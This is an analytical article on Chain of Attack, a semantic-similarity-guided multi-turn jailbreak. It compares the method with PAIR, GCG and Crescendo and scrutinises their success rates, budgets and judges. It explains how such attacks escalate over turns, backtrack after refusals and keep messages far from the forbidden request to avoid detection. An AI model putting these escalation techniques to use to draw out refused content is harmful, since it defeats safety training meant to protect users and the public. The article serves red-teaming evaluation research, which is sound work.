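# Chain of Attack: a multi-turn jailbreak of language models guided by semantic similarity

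## Jailbreak testing up to spring 2024, and Crescendo

Chain of Attack (CoA) is an automated method for testing whether a chatbot will, over several turns, give an answer it would refuse if asked directly. Yang, Tang and colleagues introduced it in *Chain of Attack* (2024), and Yang's group published a reworked method under the same name in 2025. CoA is a jailbreak method, meaning that it tries to get a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Most of the context for it comes from PAIR, which rewrites a single message until it works, and Crescendo, which carries out the attack through a conversation. Both date from the year before CoA's release.

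### Safety training and the automated search for failures

A large language model learns from internet text, much of it objectionable, and without further work it will reproduce such material on request. Developers therefore train it again, typically on preferences between better and worse replies, until it declines harmful requests. *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), lists two common additions: training data from deliberate attempts to break the model, and safety mechanisms that run while the model is in use.

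Safety training mostly works on plain requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave five commercial models 388 undisguised harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them, GPT-4 with 8.0%, and two Claude models and Google's PaLM-2 with none. Zou and colleagues describe safety training as after-the-fact repair of a model that can already generate the harmful text. A jailbreak gets the model to produce text that it can generate but would otherwise refuse to.

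People found the early jailbreaks by experimenting with prompts by hand. This is slow, the results are brittle, and a handful of prompts doesn't give a developer a success rate to compare between versions of a model. An automated search can run the same requests against many models and count how many succeed. It also spares human testers from reading large amounts of toxic text.

Zou and colleagues' search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), attaches a string of characters to a request and alters it piece by piece to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search needs access to a model's internals, so it runs on openly released models, but the strings often work on closed ones too. At least one of several strings worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

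Zou and colleagues measured this with AdvBench, a benchmark they built. Its most reused part is a list of harmful instructions on themes such as misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. The paper gives the number of instructions as 500, but the released file has 520, as *SEMA* (2026), a later jailbreak study, points out. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these requests on which an attack succeeds. They counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction as a success, and conceded that a person might have to judge whether a reply was really an evasion.

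### PAIR: attacker, target and judge

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) replaced GCG's search with a second language model. Its method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), requires only sending messages to a model and reading the replies. It uses three roles that recur in both Crescendo's automated tool and Chain of Attack. The attacker model receives the harmful objective and writes a prompt, and the target model answers it. A judge, usually another language model, scores the exchange from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. After any lower score, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new prompt. The loop ends at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

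Despite this back-and-forth, PAIR is a single-turn method, because only the attacker model has the running history. The target model receives each new prompt with no record of the ones it has already refused.

AdvBench is repetitive (24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions), so Chao and colleagues picked 50 requests that cover its range with few duplicates. Yang's group later used the same 50. Each request changes the success rate by two percentage points. PAIR succeeded on all 50 against Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training. Its success rate was 72% on PaLM-2, 62% on GPT-4, 60% on GPT-3.5, 10% on Llama-2 and 6% on each of two Claude models. The average number of queries ranged from about 12 to 34, depending on the target.

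These rates depend on much more than the target model. In a revised version of the paper, with a different attacker model and 100 requests from another benchmark, PAIR's rate was 48% on GPT-4 and 51% on GPT-3.5. PAIR ran 30 separate streams of three rounds each in that version, which allowed up to 90 queries per request. Most successes came on a stream's first or second query, so a fair part of PAIR's success seems to come from having many fresh tries, and less from learning from refusals. Any comparison between attacks has to account for this query budget, which is the number of turns, retries and restarts each attack may use.

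### Why a conversation is harder to police than a message

PAIR's prompts read as ordinary prose, so simple filters have trouble catching them. When Chao and colleagues put a filter for improbable-looking text in front of Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. But a PAIR prompt still has to state the attacker's whole aim in one message, which a good enough check could catch, whereas a multi-turn jailbreak can spread the aim across several messages.

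The difficulty starts with how chatbots produce text. A chatbot computes each reply from the entire conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. In the notation of Li and colleagues, somewhat simplified, the target model $V$ draws its reply at turn $t$ as

$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the new message and $H_{t-1}$ is the record of all previous messages and replies. The same $q_t$ can therefore meet a refusal at the start of a conversation and compliance five turns in. An attack with objective $T$ succeeds if at some turn $t \le N$ the judge's score $J(r_t, T)$ reaches a set threshold. One success anywhere within the $N$ turns is enough, so for a given conversation a longer limit can raise the measured rate and can never lower it.

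Safety checks that read one message at a time add a second weakness. Microsoft encountered this with Crescendo in 2024. Its standard prompt filters could not detect the attack because each message was harmless on its own and the pattern showed only in combination. The messages also gave the model little sign of an attack, since each asked for only slightly more than the text it had just written. Li and colleagues sort monitors by how much they observe, from a single turn to a whole session to several linked sessions. A harmful aim spread over one conversation may become visible only at the session level, however good the turn-level check is.

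### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, turned this weakness into a systematic test. The authors, all at Microsoft, posted the first version on 2 April 2024, and USENIX Security accepted the paper for 2025. A Crescendo conversation opens with a general question about the subject. Each later message asks for a little more and refers back to the model's last reply, so the user hardly has to name the aim. The authors compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

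They also tested whether the gradual build-up causes the jailbreak. They used Llama-2 70b, an open model whose output probabilities they could read, and a three-message conversation that ends with a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured compliance by the probability that the reply would open with "Sure". For the second message, this probability was 36.2% when the message was sent first and 99.99% when it followed the opening message. For the third, it was 99.9% after both earlier messages and 17.3% without the opening one. When they replaced the third message with one that named the aim outright, the probability fell below 1%. These differences are large, but they come from one model and one very mild task, and the first word of a reply is only a proxy for the rest. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, a plain-language account of the work, conclude that the cumulative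 conversation causes the jailbreak. In a further test, the probability stayed high after they deleted the most influential sentence from the model's preceding reply.

Crescendo was first run by hand, with at most four attempts per task, on ChatGPT, two Gemini services, Claude 2, Claude 3 and Llama-2 70b. It worked for almost every pairing of system and task. The attack was then automated in a tool called Crescendomation, with GPT-4 as the attacker model. At each round the attacker model gets the task, its own earlier questions, summaries of the target's replies and the judge's scores, and writes the next question. A separate refusal judge checks whether the target declined or a content filter fired. If so, the tool backtracks by deleting the refused question from the conversation that the target model sees, so the target continues as though it had never refused. The tool keeps the question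 in the attacker model's notes and tries a different one. The default budget was ten rounds and at most ten backtracks per run, with ten independent runs per task.

The Crescendo paper tested its attack on 15 tasks of its own, covering areas such as illegal activities, self-harm, misinformation and hate speech, with ten runs per task. The attack succeeded against GPT-4 at least twice on every task, and against Claude 3 at least once. Against Gemini-Pro, it succeeded in at least six runs on every task and in all ten on nine of them. It failed in every run on one task against GPT-3.5 and on two against Llama-2 70b. The smaller Llama-2 7b resisted the attack about as well as the 70b version, which surprised the authors.

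Some of these tasks were weak tests of a jailbreak because the models did not reliably refuse them. Gemini-Pro carried out four of the 15 when asked directly, and GPT-4 also carried out some. Llama-2 70b refused all 15, so Crescendo's successes against it are the clearest evidence that the attack changed a model's behavior, even though its success rates were lower there.

AdvBench gives a better basis for comparison. The conference version of the paper reports results on 50 AdvBench requests, again with ten runs each, and includes results for several rival methods. These include many-shot jailbreaking, which fills one long prompt with example exchanges, and the Contextual Interaction Attack, which also uses several rounds. Chain of Attack had the lowest average success rate of the methods compared.

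| Method | GPT-4: average over runs | GPT-4: at least one success | Gemini-Pro: average over runs | Gemini-Pro: at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |

The average estimates how often a single run works. The other figure is the share of requests that succeeded at least once, which was 49 of 50 for Crescendo on GPT-4 and all 50 on Gemini-Pro. It describes the results for an attacker willing to start over, since a request that succeeds in one run out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. In the paper's abstract, Crescendo is "29-61%" ahead on GPT-4 and "49-71%" ahead on Gemini-Pro. Those figures are the gaps in average success divided by Crescendo's own rate. In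 percentage points, the lead was 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini-Pro.

Russinovich and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 100 tasks drawn at random from HarmBench, a newer benchmark. Crescendo's average success rate was 63.2%, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. Crescendo succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks, and many-shot jailbreaking on 70%. When they took questions that had worked on one model and replayed them on another, most tasks still succeeded, but less often than with a conversation made for that target, and the success rate for a couple of tasks fell to nearly zero.

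All of these counts depend on a judge that makes mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the attacks and graded the replies, and in the GPT-4 tests it was also the target. It sometimes judged that a reply fulfilled the task but still recorded a failure because the content broke safety rules. The authors added a second judge to catch such cases and read the highest-scoring replies themselves. For Claude 3, they found at least three successes on one task that the judge had missed. The judge could also have counted failures as successes, and the authors did not check every reply by hand. Small differences between methods therefore deserve little weight, though Crescendo's lead on Gemini-Pro is too large to dismiss for this reason.

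The success rates were measured on models from 2023 and early 2024, and are little evidence of how often the same tool would succeed on their successors. The general weakness to multi-turn attacks lasted at least into 2025, when *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a July workshop paper by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, still described leading models and defenses as susceptible to them.

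Chain of Attack appeared about five weeks after Crescendo. Yang and colleagues do not cite Crescendo or compare their method with it; their outside baselines are PAIR and plain direct requests. Their main experiments also omit GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, the two models used for Crescendo's AdvBench results, so readers cannot directly compare the two papers' success rates.

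## The May 2024 paper: method and reported success rates

Chain of Attack (CoA) rests on Yang and colleagues' hypothesis that the target model's replies grow closer in meaning to the forbidden request as a successful multi-turn jailbreak proceeds. An attacker could then measure this closeness to track progress at every turn, well before any reply counts as a jailbreak. Consistent with this hypothesis, *TROJail* (2025) later found that the replies' relevance to the original request rose steadily in successful multi-turn conversations but not in failed ones. This correlation doesn't show that choosing each step by its similarity score makes an attack more likely to work, which CoA also assumes.

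### How the method chooses its next step

Before the conversation starts, a language model writes a seed chain, a planned sequence of messages that approach the forbidden request over several turns. CoA sends these messages to the target model one at a time and decides after each reply whether to keep to the plan. If a message needs changing, an attacker model writes a replacement using the turn number, the last message, the target's reply, a score for that reply and that request. Yang and colleagues call this full method CoA-Feedback. In their results, plain "CoA" means the seed chain sent unchanged.

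The decision depends on three similarity scores. The target model $V$ answers each message $q_t$ twice, once with the conversation history $H_{t-1}$ and once without it:

$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad r'_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t).$$

CoA then compares three replies with the forbidden request $T$:

$$S(t) = \text{sim}(r_t, T), \qquad S'(t) = \text{sim}(r'_t, T), \qquad S(t-1) = \text{sim}(r_{t-1}, T).$$

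$S(t)$ is the score of the current reply, $S'(t)$ is the score of the reply to the same message without the history, and $S(t-1)$ is the score of the previous turn's reply. Comparing $S(t)$ with $S(t-1)$ shows whether the conversation has moved toward the request. Comparing $S(t)$ with $S'(t)$ shows whether the history is helping. There are four possible moves:

- Advance to the next message if $S(t)$ is higher than both other scores.
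- Step back to the previous turn if $S(t)$ is below $S(t-1)$ while $S'(t)$ is above it. The message does well alone and badly in this conversation, so the history is to blame.
- Rewrite the message in all other cases.
- Stop when the judge records a success or the attack reaches its limit.

Some invented scores show how the rule works. Suppose the previous reply scored $S(t-1) = 0.50$.

| $S(t)$, with history | $S'(t)$, without history | Move | Reason |
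|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.44 | Advance | The reply is closer than the last one, and the history helped |
| 0.41 | 0.55 | Step back | The message gains ground alone but loses it in this conversation |
| 0.41 | 0.45 | Rewrite | The message loses ground with or without the history |
| 0.58 | 0.62 | Rewrite | The reply is closer, but the message does better alone |

In the last case, the conversation has made progress, but the message does worse with the history than without it, so CoA doesn't advance. It doesn't step back either, because it does that only when the score has fallen since the previous turn.

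Stepping back resembles the backtracking in Crescendo's automated tool, but it doesn't require a refusal. CoA can step back after a cooperative reply if the reply has drifted away from the request.

### What the similarity score can and cannot show

The scores come from SimCSE, a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) trained one version to match each sentence with a slightly altered encoding of itself. They trained another on pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other, with contradictory sentences as counterexamples. On standard tests of semantic similarity, which don't measure harm, the two versions reached average rank correlations of 76.3% and 81.6%.

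A harmless reply can therefore stay on topic, and an account of a crime's history, advice on preventing it, or a refusal that repeats the request could all score well. A harmful reply could also score poorly, because the request is a single short instruction and a reply that carries it out may run to several paragraphs that don't much resemble it. CoA uses similarity only to steer the conversation, and a judge evaluates each reply, so a misleading score wastes turns but does not by itself produce a false success.

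### The experiments

Yang and colleagues used two sets of 50 requests from AdvBench. The first was the set selected for PAIR. The second, which they called GCG50, contained the 50 requests that OpenAI's moderation tool rated most toxic.

The target models were the open models Vicuna (13 billion parameters), Llama-2 (7 billion), ChatGLM2 (6 billion) and Baichuan2 (7 billion), and OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5-turbo. Vicuna also wrote the seed chains and served as the attacker model. GPT-3.5-turbo also judged the replies, so any leniency in its judgments raises the reported success rates.

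Each conversation could have up to five turns, and each attack up to 20 iterations. CoA generated three initial chains and three message updates, and the target's replies could run to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The comparison included PAIR and a "standard" condition, in which the target model received the request alone.

| Request set | Method | Vicuna | Llama-2 | ChatGLM2 | Baichuan2 | GPT-3.5 |
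|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR's 50 | Standard | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | PAIR | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| | CoA (seed chain only) | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| | CoA-Feedback | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| GCG50 | Standard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | PAIR | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| | CoA (seed chain only) | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
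| | CoA-Feedback | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

CoA-Feedback had a higher success rate than PAIR in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Vicuna on PAIR's own requests, where CoA-Feedback reached 0.96 and PAIR reached 1.00. CoA-Feedback's rates ranged from 0.28 on Llama-2 to 0.96 on Vicuna. The near-zero "standard" rates show that these models refused the bare requests, which was not true of some tasks in Crescendo's own test set.

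The seed chain alone, a multi-turn conversation planned in advance, had a lower success rate in every comparison than PAIR, which revises a single message after each failure. Adding feedback raised the seed chain's success rate by between 0.24 and 0.66.

It is less clear which part of the feedback produced this gain, because CoA-Feedback has the similarity rule, an attacker model that reads the target's replies, and more chances to try again, while the seed-chain condition has none of these. A fair test of the similarity rule would keep the rewriting and the number of attempts the same but choose the moves some other way, and none of the four conditions in the table does this. The results support feedback as a whole but provide little evidence about whether SimCSE scores are a good way to guide it.

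Most successful conversations took about three turns. Yang and colleagues observed that with more aggressive requests, their method tended to become a single-turn jailbreak. These cases fit the hypothesis poorly, since a jailbreak that works in one turn has no gradual approach to measure. The method needed more calls to the attacker model on GCG50 and Llama-2.

Successful attacks averaged fewer than 20 calls to the attacker model, which Yang and colleagues describe as in line with PAIR. This average leaves out failed attacks and counts only attacker calls. The similarity rule needs a second reply from the target model whenever there is a history to remove, so the number of attacker calls understates the number of target calls.

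### Replaying successful conversations on other models

Yang and colleagues also took conversations that had jailbroken Vicuna or GPT-3.5 and replayed them on other models. This is the only test that includes GPT-4.

| Replayed on | PAIR's 50, made for Vicuna | PAIR's 50, made for GPT-3.5 | GCG50, made for Vicuna | GCG50, made for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | – | 0.353 | – | 0.103 |
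| Llama-2 | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.103 |
| ChatGLM2 | 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.207 | 0.295 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.267 | 0.618 | 0.414 | 0.471 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.178 | – | 0.448 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.133 | 0.415 | 0.345 | 0.310 |

On GPT-4, between 0.133 and 0.415 of the replayed conversations succeeded. These are shares of the conversations that had already worked once, not of all 50 requests. The 0.415 figure is for the roughly two thirds of PAIR's requests that had succeeded on GPT-3.5, so it corresponds to about 0.28 of all 50.

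The exact counts are uncertain. For example, CoA-Feedback succeeded on 48 of PAIR's requests against Vicuna, but no whole number of successes out of 48 gives a rate of 0.133, whereas six out of 45 does.

Replayed conversations rarely worked on Llama-2, with success rates between 0 and 10.3%. Results on other models were erratic. Conversations made for Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 in 17.8% of cases with PAIR's requests and 44.8% with GCG50, although GCG50 was meant to contain the more toxic requests. Wherever the main experiments allow a comparison, replaying did worse than a conversation made for the target model. Crescendo showed the same general pattern. Part of the attack's strength evidently comes from adapting to the target model.

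### How far the results support the claim to outperform existing methods

The paper's abstract states that CoA outperforms existing attack methods, but PAIR is the only existing method in the comparison. The experiments therefore cannot show that similarity scores guide a conversation better than Crescendo or any other multi-turn attack.

The lead over PAIR is also less certain than nine wins out of ten suggests, because each rate rests on only 50 requests. On GPT-3.5 with PAIR's set, 0.68 against 0.60 means 34 successes against 30. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty in such a gap. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 95% margin is

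$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{50} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} \approx 0.19.$$

CoA-Feedback's observed lead over PAIR is 0.08, with a margin of error of 0.19, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 0.27 lead for CoA-Feedback to a 0.11 lead for PAIR.

In the same calculation for the other nine comparisons, only the two Llama-2 gaps exceed their margins. On GCG50, the gap between 0.32 and 0.06 (16 successes against 3) clearly exceeds its margin of about 0.15. On PAIR's requests, the gap between 0.28 and 0.10 only just exceeds its margin.

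Even these margins may be too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the standard formula on simulated benchmarks and found that it usually understates the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

The formula fails at a rate of 1.00, such as PAIR's on Vicuna, because it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, an alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives a range of 0.93 to 1.00 for PAIR and 0.87 to 0.99 for CoA-Feedback. These ranges overlap, so CoA-Feedback's one loss is no more decisive than most of its wins.

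Treating the samples as independent is a simplification, since both methods were tested on the same requests. Miller recommends comparing results question by question in this situation. Some requests are hard for any method, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation, which usually reduces the margin of error. But it requires knowing which requests each method succeeded on, and the published table gives only totals.

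In the GPT-3.5 comparison, the most favorable case for CoA is that CoA-Feedback succeeded on all 30 requests where PAIR succeeded, plus four more. Even then, the evidence that CoA-Feedback is better would be weak, because if the two methods were equally good, all four differing results would favor the same method one time in eight.

The results look stronger together than individually. Across the ten comparisons, CoA-Feedback succeeded 352 times out of 500 and PAIR 292 times. The 500 trials are not independent, because the same requests recur across the five target models. GCG50 may also contain near-duplicates, since AdvBench is repetitive and selecting requests by toxicity does not remove repeats. Miller found that accounting for related questions can make the uncertainty up to three times as large. Still, the results consistently favor CoA-Feedback, so it more likely than not has some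 average advantage over PAIR in these tests and with this judge.

The PAIR baseline may also have been measured under different conditions from CoA. Three of the PAIR rates in the table, 1.00 on Vicuna, 0.10 on Llama-2 and 0.60 on GPT-3.5, are identical to those that Chao and colleagues published in October 2023. A new run could have produced the same numbers, but the simpler explanation is that Yang and colleagues reused them. In the original PAIR experiments, an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 gave it the top score, PAIR could send up to 60 queries, and the target's replies were limited to 150 tokens, half the length allowed in the CoA experiments. If the rates were reused, the stricter judge would put PAIR at a disadvantage, while the larger query budget would help it.

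Chao and colleagues did not report results for the other seven pairings of model and request set, so Yang's group presumably ran those itself. CoA-Feedback led in all seven, by 0.08 to 0.26, and these results are the better evidence for its advantage.

A difference in the number of attempts can affect success rates more than a difference in method. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Comparison requires valid measurement* using Llama-2 7B, which CoA also targeted. They sent the model 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak, at a setting that makes its replies highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

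That figure doesn't carry over directly to CoA, because many of the 160 requests were mild and the model already answered some of them at the first attempt. But it shows why a comparison with the "standard" condition should account for repeated attempts. If Yang and colleagues sent each bare request only once, the near-zero rates in that condition can't be used to determine how much CoA-Feedback gained simply from trying up to 20 times. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing a new jailbreak with plain repetition of the request when reporting at-least-one-success rates.

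The 2024 paper did not test any defenses and left that to future work. Its success rates are for models with whatever safety training they had, but no separate filter or monitor reading the conversation.

All the target models are now several generations old. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of GPT-3.5-turbo and the original GPT-4 for 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. By November, it was also preparing to retire GPT-5 and recommending GPT-6.1 as the replacement. Researchers can still run the open models from 2024, but with GPT-3.5-turbo withdrawn they would need a different judge, so their results would not be directly comparable with the original rates.

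## The 2025 version and the retests of 2026

In July 2025, Yang's group published a second paper called *Chain of Attack*, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The new method still uses an attacker model, SimCSE scores and a limit of five turns and 20 iterations, but writes messages and chooses moves differently. In 2026, other researchers retested the 2024 version alongside Crescendo.

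### An interrogation in place of a plan

Yang and colleagues compare the reworked attack to a police interrogation, with the target model as the suspect. They take two questioning styles from research on interrogation. In the accusatorial style, the attacker follows one line of questioning, making each question narrower than the last. In the information-gathering style, the attacker asks broader, related questions and combines the answers at the end. Each attack uses only one style.

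The 2025 version has no seed chain. The attacker model writes each message during the conversation, using the record of everything exchanged so far.

The method scores the messages as well as the replies. A message too close to the forbidden request can reveal the aim and trigger a refusal, which Yang and colleagues call "intent exposure". The method therefore subtracts the message's similarity score from the reply's, which favors messages that stay far from the request but draw replies close to it. The evidence for this principle comes from 1,500 messages that GPT-4o generated for a single request about hacking. In that sample, messages closer to the request also tended to draw closer replies, until refusals set in. Keeping messages far from the request therefore conflicts to some extent with drawing close replies, and the subtraction is a compromise between the two.

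The possible moves are still to advance, rewrite, step back or stop, but the choice is now partly random. The accusatorial attack usually advances after a reply that scores at least as well as the previous one, though it sometimes rewrites. After a worse reply, it usually rewrites and occasionally steps back. The information-gathering attack mainly requires each reply to stay above a minimum score. Unlike the 2024 rule, neither style compares the reply with one produced without the conversation history.

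Yang and colleagues did not test these changes separately. Their only ablation varies the maximum number of turns, and they did not include the 2024 version as a baseline, so the paper's results cannot show whether the rework improved the method. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (October 2025), Nihal, Wen and colleagues also built on the 2024 version. They added five conversation patterns, called the result PE-CoA and tested it on twelve models.

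### How the 83% is counted

The 2025 experiments used 50 requests, five in each of ten categories of harm. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 8 or more counted as a success, whereas the original PAIR experiments had required a 10.

The main comparison covers five target models and four rival methods that need no access to a model's internals. PAP is a single-message attack based on persuasion, ArtPrompt hides words in pictures made of text characters, and CoSafe is a collection of multi-turn test dialogues.

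| Method | Llama-2 7B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 39% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| ArtPrompt | 20% | 64% | 38% | 20% | 76% | 44% |
| PAIR | 22% | 74% | 88% | 2% | 72% | 52% |
| PAP | 68% | 78% | 88% | 6% | 82% | 64% |
| CoA, accusatorial | 80% | 74% | 96% | 12% | 80% | 66% |
| CoA, information-gathering | 82% | 86% | 88% | 26% | 90% | 74% |
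| CoA, both styles pooled | 94% | 92% | 96% | 36% | 98% | 83% |

(The five accusatorial rates actually average 68%, not the published 66%.)

CoA's rate averaged 83%, compared with 64% for PAP, the best of these baselines. It ranged from 36% on Claude to 98% on Gemini. On five further models, it ranged from 86% on DeepSeek-R1 to 100% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

These are pooled rates. Each request got three trials in each style, and it counted as broken if any of the six succeeded. Pooling can make a modest attack look strong. If a single trial worked one time in four on every request, six independent trials would break

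$$1 - 0.75^6 \approx 82\%$$

of them. Real requests differ in difficulty, so this calculation cannot recover CoA's single-trial rate, but it shows how far 83% may be from the chance that one conversation succeeds.

Against Claude 3 Haiku, the accusatorial style succeeded on 6 of the 50 requests and the information-gathering style on 13. The pooled total was 18, so only one request can have succeeded with both styles. If the two sets of successes were unrelated, they would overlap on about 1.6 requests on average. The model's failures therefore look more like occasional lapses spread over many requests than a consistent weakness on a few.

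Yang and colleagues describe the repeated tries as part of CoA's setup and don't say how many the baselines got. If the baselines had fewer, some of CoA's 19-point lead comes from the extra tries. The information-gathering style alone, with three tries per request, still averaged ten points higher than PAP. The accusatorial style did slightly worse than PAP on GPT-4o mini and Gemini.

The 2025 paper did not compare CoA with Crescendo, although Crescendo had appeared 15 months earlier. The only multi-turn baseline was CoSafe, which averaged 9%. Like the 2024 paper, the 2025 paper therefore provides no evidence that CoA outperforms other adaptive multi-turn attacks.

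### MT-JailBench: equal budgets and three judges

Zhang, Wei and colleagues made that comparison in *MT-JailBench* (May 2026), using the 2024 version of CoA. They tested five multi-turn attacks: CoA, Crescendo, Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. All five used the same attacker model, Qwen-2.5 32B, and the same 159 HarmBench requests. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3.

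Zhang and colleagues ran each attack with two query budgets. The large budget allowed up to 50 interactions (exchanges with the target model) and followed each method's original configuration as far as possible. The small budget allowed ten interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Both budgets limited conversations to five turns. The large budget probably gave CoA more interactions than it had in the 2024 experiments, which stopped at 20 iterations.

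They also counted successes in two ways. One count used each attack's own judge, and the other required three judges to agree: the yes-or-no judges adapted from CoA and FITD, and a judge that grades replies on a five-point scale. Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming used the five-point judge as their own in these tests.

| Target | Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, all judges | Small budget, all judges |
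|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| | Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| | Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | CoA | 97.5% | 84.3% | 44.0% | 40.3% |
| | Crescendo | 72.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CoA | 83.7% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| | Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 52.8% | 45.9% |

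The two controls together reverse the ranking. CoA beats Crescendo on all four models with the large budget and CoA's own judge, but Crescendo leads on all four with the small budget and all three judges. On GPT-5, CoA's rate is more than three times Crescendo's without the controls. It falls from 81.1% to 45.9% when only the budget shrinks, to 20.8% when only the judging changes, and to 11.3% with both controls, compared with 18.3% for Crescendo. On GPT-4o, the rates with both controls are 44.7% for CoA and 67.3% for Crescendo.

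Crescendo's lead is more certain on some models than on others. Treating the samples as independent, as in the earlier comparison with PAIR, gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points on GPT-4o and both Llama models. Crescendo's 23-point leads on GPT-4o and the larger Llama clearly exceed that margin, but its 11-point lead on the smaller Llama barely does. On GPT-5, the lead is 7 points and the margin is about 8, so that result alone does not show which attack is better.

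X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating language models to plan and revise the conversation, beat Crescendo on GPT-5, reaching 25.2% with both controls. It came second on the other three models. CoA was third on all four, and ActorBreaker and FITD had rates between 7.6% and 28.9%.

### Why CoA's rates fall

In its original form, CoA keeps rewriting and stepping back until it succeeds or runs out of budget, so a limit of ten interactions cuts its search short. Zhang and colleagues' implementation of Crescendo retries a message only after a refusal, so a conversation with few refusals ends after about five interactions and leaves most of the larger budget unused. Crescendo's rates changed by no more than about five points between budgets, while CoA's fell by 12 to 35.

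CoA may need slightly fewer queries than the benchmark suggests. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, CoA steps back whenever the current reply scores below both comparison replies, so it steps back more often than it would under the rule in the 2024 paper.

The choice of judge matters even more. CoA's judge is supposed to record a success only when a reply fully carries out the request, but its instructions include a worked example in which a reply that opens with a refusal and then offers some related material is scored as a success. On GPT-5 with the large budget, CoA's judge recorded 129 successes out of 159, while all three judges accepted only 33.

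Many of the successes that the larger budget added were doubtful in this way. On GPT-5, it added 56 successes by CoA's own count, but only 15 when all three judges had to agree.

However, the strict count probably understates CoA's success somewhat. Zhang and colleagues applied the additional judges after each attack had finished, and an attack finishes when its own judge records a success. A lenient judge can therefore end a CoA conversation at a partial answer, with turns still left, and the other judges then reject that answer. Crescendo used the stricter five-point judge from the start, so it was less likely to stop at a partial answer. CoA might have done better than 11.3% on GPT-5 if a stricter judge had decided when to stop. All three judges also ran on GPT-4o, with different instructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent models.

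*SEMA*, a February 2026 study, separately tested the 2024 version of CoA as one of its baselines. With one attempt per HarmBench request, CoA's success rate averaged 16.4% across three target models, against 40.9% for Crescendo. Both attacks developed their messages in conversation with GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers then ran those messages on the other targets, which could have hurt an attack that depends on adapting to its target. But the gap was just as wide on GPT-4.1 mini itself, at 19.5% against 47.8%. Several of the study's authors work at Microsoft, where Crescendo was developed, but Zhang and colleagues, who are at the University of California and affiliated institutes, also found that Crescendo did better than CoA.

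The study also shows that CoA's measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. On GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, CoA succeeded on 42.1% of AdvBench requests when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 1.9% when a language model judged the replies. Most of the replies without a refusal phrase evidently did not provide what was requested. Crescendo's rate also fell under the stricter judge, from 58.5% to 21.2%, but a much larger share of its successes still counted.

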